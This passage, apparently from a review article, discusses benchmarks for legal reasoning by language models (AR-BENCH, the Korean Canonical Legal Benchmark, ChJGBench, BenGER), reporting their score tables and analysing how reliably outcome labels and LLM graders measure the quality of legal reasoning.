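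Li and colleagues tested 14 language models, most of them from 2025. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Finding errors, accuracy | Finding errors, macro-F1 | Correcting errors, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 86.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 88.0 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 76.6 | 61.9 |
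| LawLLM-7B | 26.3 | 25.0 | 31.3 |

The published precision and recall imply that about 80 per cent of the judgements in the test belong to the same class, so always predicting that class would be about 80 per cent accurate. GPT-4o is barely above that, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's gain is about 0.6. GPT-5.1 found errors fairly well but corrected only half of them, so noticing an error is evidently easier than knowing what the law requires instead.

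A program can correct a wrong charge without reviewing the judgement, by ignoring what the court wrote and predicting the charge from the facts. LADAN, a 2020 classifier trained on facts and outcomes from *CAIL2018*, predicted the right charge in 95.7 per cent of the *AR-BENCH* cases on which Li and colleagues tested it. Its macro-F1 was only 52.9, so it failed on many rare charges, where a wrong conviction may be most likely.

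The way the errors were made may also make them easier to detect. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max only the facts and the altered ruling, its macro-F1 for finding errors was 87.1. Adding the court's original reasoning raised the score to 95.1, but the model then only had to detect a mismatch between the reasoning and the ruling. When the reasoning was altered too, which is the more realistic setting, the score was 91.5. Some of that reasoning came from another case, so it may have fitted the facts badly.

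Adding the text of the law articles lowered the score to 92.8 with the original reasoning and to 88.3 with the altered reasoning, where the articles could be the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the legal text adds noise. The drop is a little surprising, since the task is to check a ruling against the law.

The paper also reports that people did substantially better than the models on 150 of the judgements. This is true for correcting errors, where people had a macro-F1 of 70.1 and Qwen3-Max had 53.8. For finding errors, the scores were nearly equal, at 49.5 and 48.5. These look like chance level but probably aren't. If all 150 judgements contained an error, the highest possible macro-F1 would be 50, because the F1 for error-free judgements would be zero. People would then have found about 147 of the errors and the model about 141. Such a sample cannot show how often either would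 wrongly flag a sound judgement.

The correct answer in *AR-BENCH* is always the court's original decision, so its labels again come from court records. A model would lose points for objecting to a real mistake in an unaltered judgement. Judgements that an appeal court reversed for misapplying the law, such as some in *AppellateGen*, would be a harder test and would not depend on the students' idea of an error.

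### Knowing the law and applying it

A model can also answer wrongly because it does not know the relevant law, which is not a failure of reasoning. In *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark*, Oh, Hwang and On (2025) separate legal knowledge from reasoning by asking each question twice, once alone and once with the court precedents needed to answer it. The 283 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, and 169 essay questions come from the Korean bar exam. The precedents are those that legal experts cited in their published solutions, three or four per question on average.

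The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly and of essay points earned, for five of the more than 30 models tested.

| Model | Choice, alone | Choice, with precedents | Essay, alone | Essay, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 57.5 | 72.8 |
| o3 | 50.2 | 83.4 | 51.2 | 69.4 |
| A.X 4.0 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 34.7 | 52.4 |
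| GPT-4.1 | 47.9 | 72.0 | 42.4 | 65.1 |

When given only the multiple-choice questions, o3 and A.X 4.0, a model specialised in Korean, score one point apart, but o3 leads by 12 points when both are also given the precedents. The wider gap, which a single score would not show, suggests that A.X 4.0 had learned about as much Korean law as o3 but was less able to use a precedent it was given. Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern across groups of models. Small models trained to reason at length scored about six points below large models without such training when neither had the precedents, but matched them when both did.

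Giving a model the precedents still does not completely isolate reasoning. The experts who chose them knew the answer, so the model does not have to identify which decisions matter, and some options may closely follow the wording of a precedent. As with any label, a model can also match the correct multiple-choice answer for a bad reason.

The essays test more of the reasoning because they give points for the steps. In one question, a man assaulted by a friend sued for damages in April 2022 and returned to the matter in June 2024. One point is for stating that the claim had a three-year time limit, which ran out in May 2023. Another is for explaining that suing over a specified part of a claim does not stop the time limit from running on the rest. A student who guessed the right sum would earn neither point. The model in the invented refund example had failed to learn this kind of deadline.

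Even with the right precedents, the best model lost a quarter of the essay points. The models tested date from 2025, so this figure doesn't show what current models can do. The multiple-choice answers come from the exam's own key and the essay marking scheme comes from the experts' solutions, so neither is taken from court outcomes.

### Scoring the reasons in a judgement

In *ChJGBench*, the model writes the reasoning and ruling of a Chinese judgement from the earlier parts, including the court's findings of fact. Hu and colleagues score the charges, payments and other outcomes already described, and also whether the model cites the same law articles as the court, identifies the same disputed issues and gives the same grounds. The scores for outcomes and reasons therefore refer to the same documents.

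The table covers civil cases. "Outcome" is the macro-F1 for predicting whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the claims. The other two columns report different kinds of F1 score, so models can be compared within each column, but the two columns can't be compared with each other.

| Model | Outcome | Grounds | Law articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.828 | 0.657 | 0.595 |
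| GPT-5.4 | 0.800 | 0.635 | 0.465 |
| LegalOne | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.782 | 0.698 | 0.232 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.780 | 0.722 | 0.442 |
| Grok-4 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.741 | 0.650 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.685 | 0.511 | 0.173 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | 0.626 | 0.402 | 0.079 |

The two models with the worst outcome scores also gave the worst grounds, so outcome scores do indicate something about the quality of a model's reasons. They indicate very little among the better models, where the three that predicted outcomes best all scored lower on grounds than the next three. LegalOne, a small model trained for legal work, came third on outcomes and seventh on grounds.

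Criminal cases show a similar gap within a single model. Grok-4 scored highest on charges, at 0.977, but scored only 0.667 on whether a defendant counted as a repeat offender, which can affect the sentence. The best score on that question was 0.753.

The scores for law articles may understate how well models know the rules, because a citation counts only if both the statute and the article number match the court's. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, and the cases date from 2019 to 2024. A model that cited the Code in a case under the old law, or the reverse, would make a legal error and get no credit, even if it knew the rule and the two provisions had the same content.

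*ChJGBench* takes the court's own reasons as the model answer, so it still tests agreement with the court, now on its reasoning. A judgement can often rest on more than one valid ground. A model that rejected a claim because the contract was void would lose points if the court had rejected it for being late, even though both reasons might be sound.

Better reasoning does not necessarily make predictions more accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, trained annotators assessed GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases. The analyses had all the expected parts but little substance. A prompt designed by experts made the reasoning more comprehensive but the predictions no more accurate, although 22 scored cases are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

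However, some evidence suggests that outcome and reasoning usually go together, at least in some legal problems. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, counts answers that reach the right outcome but apply the law to the facts weakly. One of its collections has 18 of these among 6,959 answers, and 16 with a wrong outcome and a sound application. But the same collection has 992 answers in the category "long but shallow", so the low counts may also reflect a narrow definition of weak application.

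### Who marks the reasons

Grading legal reasoning takes lawyers a long time. According to the survey of legal evaluation by Hu and colleagues, tests of reasoning rely heavily on criteria written by hand, which makes them hard to apply to large datasets. The Korean and Chinese benchmarks therefore use language models as graders, so their reasoning scores are only as reliable as those models' grading.

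For the Korean essays, a lawyer helped to draft the marking scheme for one question in each subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote the schemes for the other questions from the experts' solutions. Three lawyers checked 744 of the 2,739 marking points and corrected 13. Gemini also marks the essays. When lawyers marked 41 of them too, their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.88 on the easier questions but only about 0.7 on the harder ones. Oh and colleagues write that the lawyers also agreed less with each other on hard questions, but their figures show that this agreement rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96. Gemini therefore seems to be the source of the disagreement, which is greatest on the questions that demand the most reasoning.

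Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the essays and was also one of the models tested. With precedents, it ranked third on the essays, ahead of o3. There is little sign that its grading favoured its own answers, because it did about as well as o3 on the multiple-choice questions, which need no grader.

In *ChJGBench*, the grader, Qwen3-Plus, only lists the main grounds in the generated and real judgements and labels each pair as equivalent, partly equivalent or different. A fixed formula turns the labels into a score. On 50 pairs of grounds, the grader's labels agreed with the majority of three legal professionals at a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for disputed issues. Some of the disagreements arose because the model that wrote the judgement had reasoned differently from the court but in a legally plausible way, and marking such answers correctly matters most in a test of reasoning.

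*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found weaker results when models judged the quality of legal reasoning more broadly. The models gave consistent marks across repeated runs but agreed only weakly with the trained annotators, so consistency is no evidence that the marks are right. Lawyers still need to mark a sample with enough hard cases and unusual arguments to show where the models fail.
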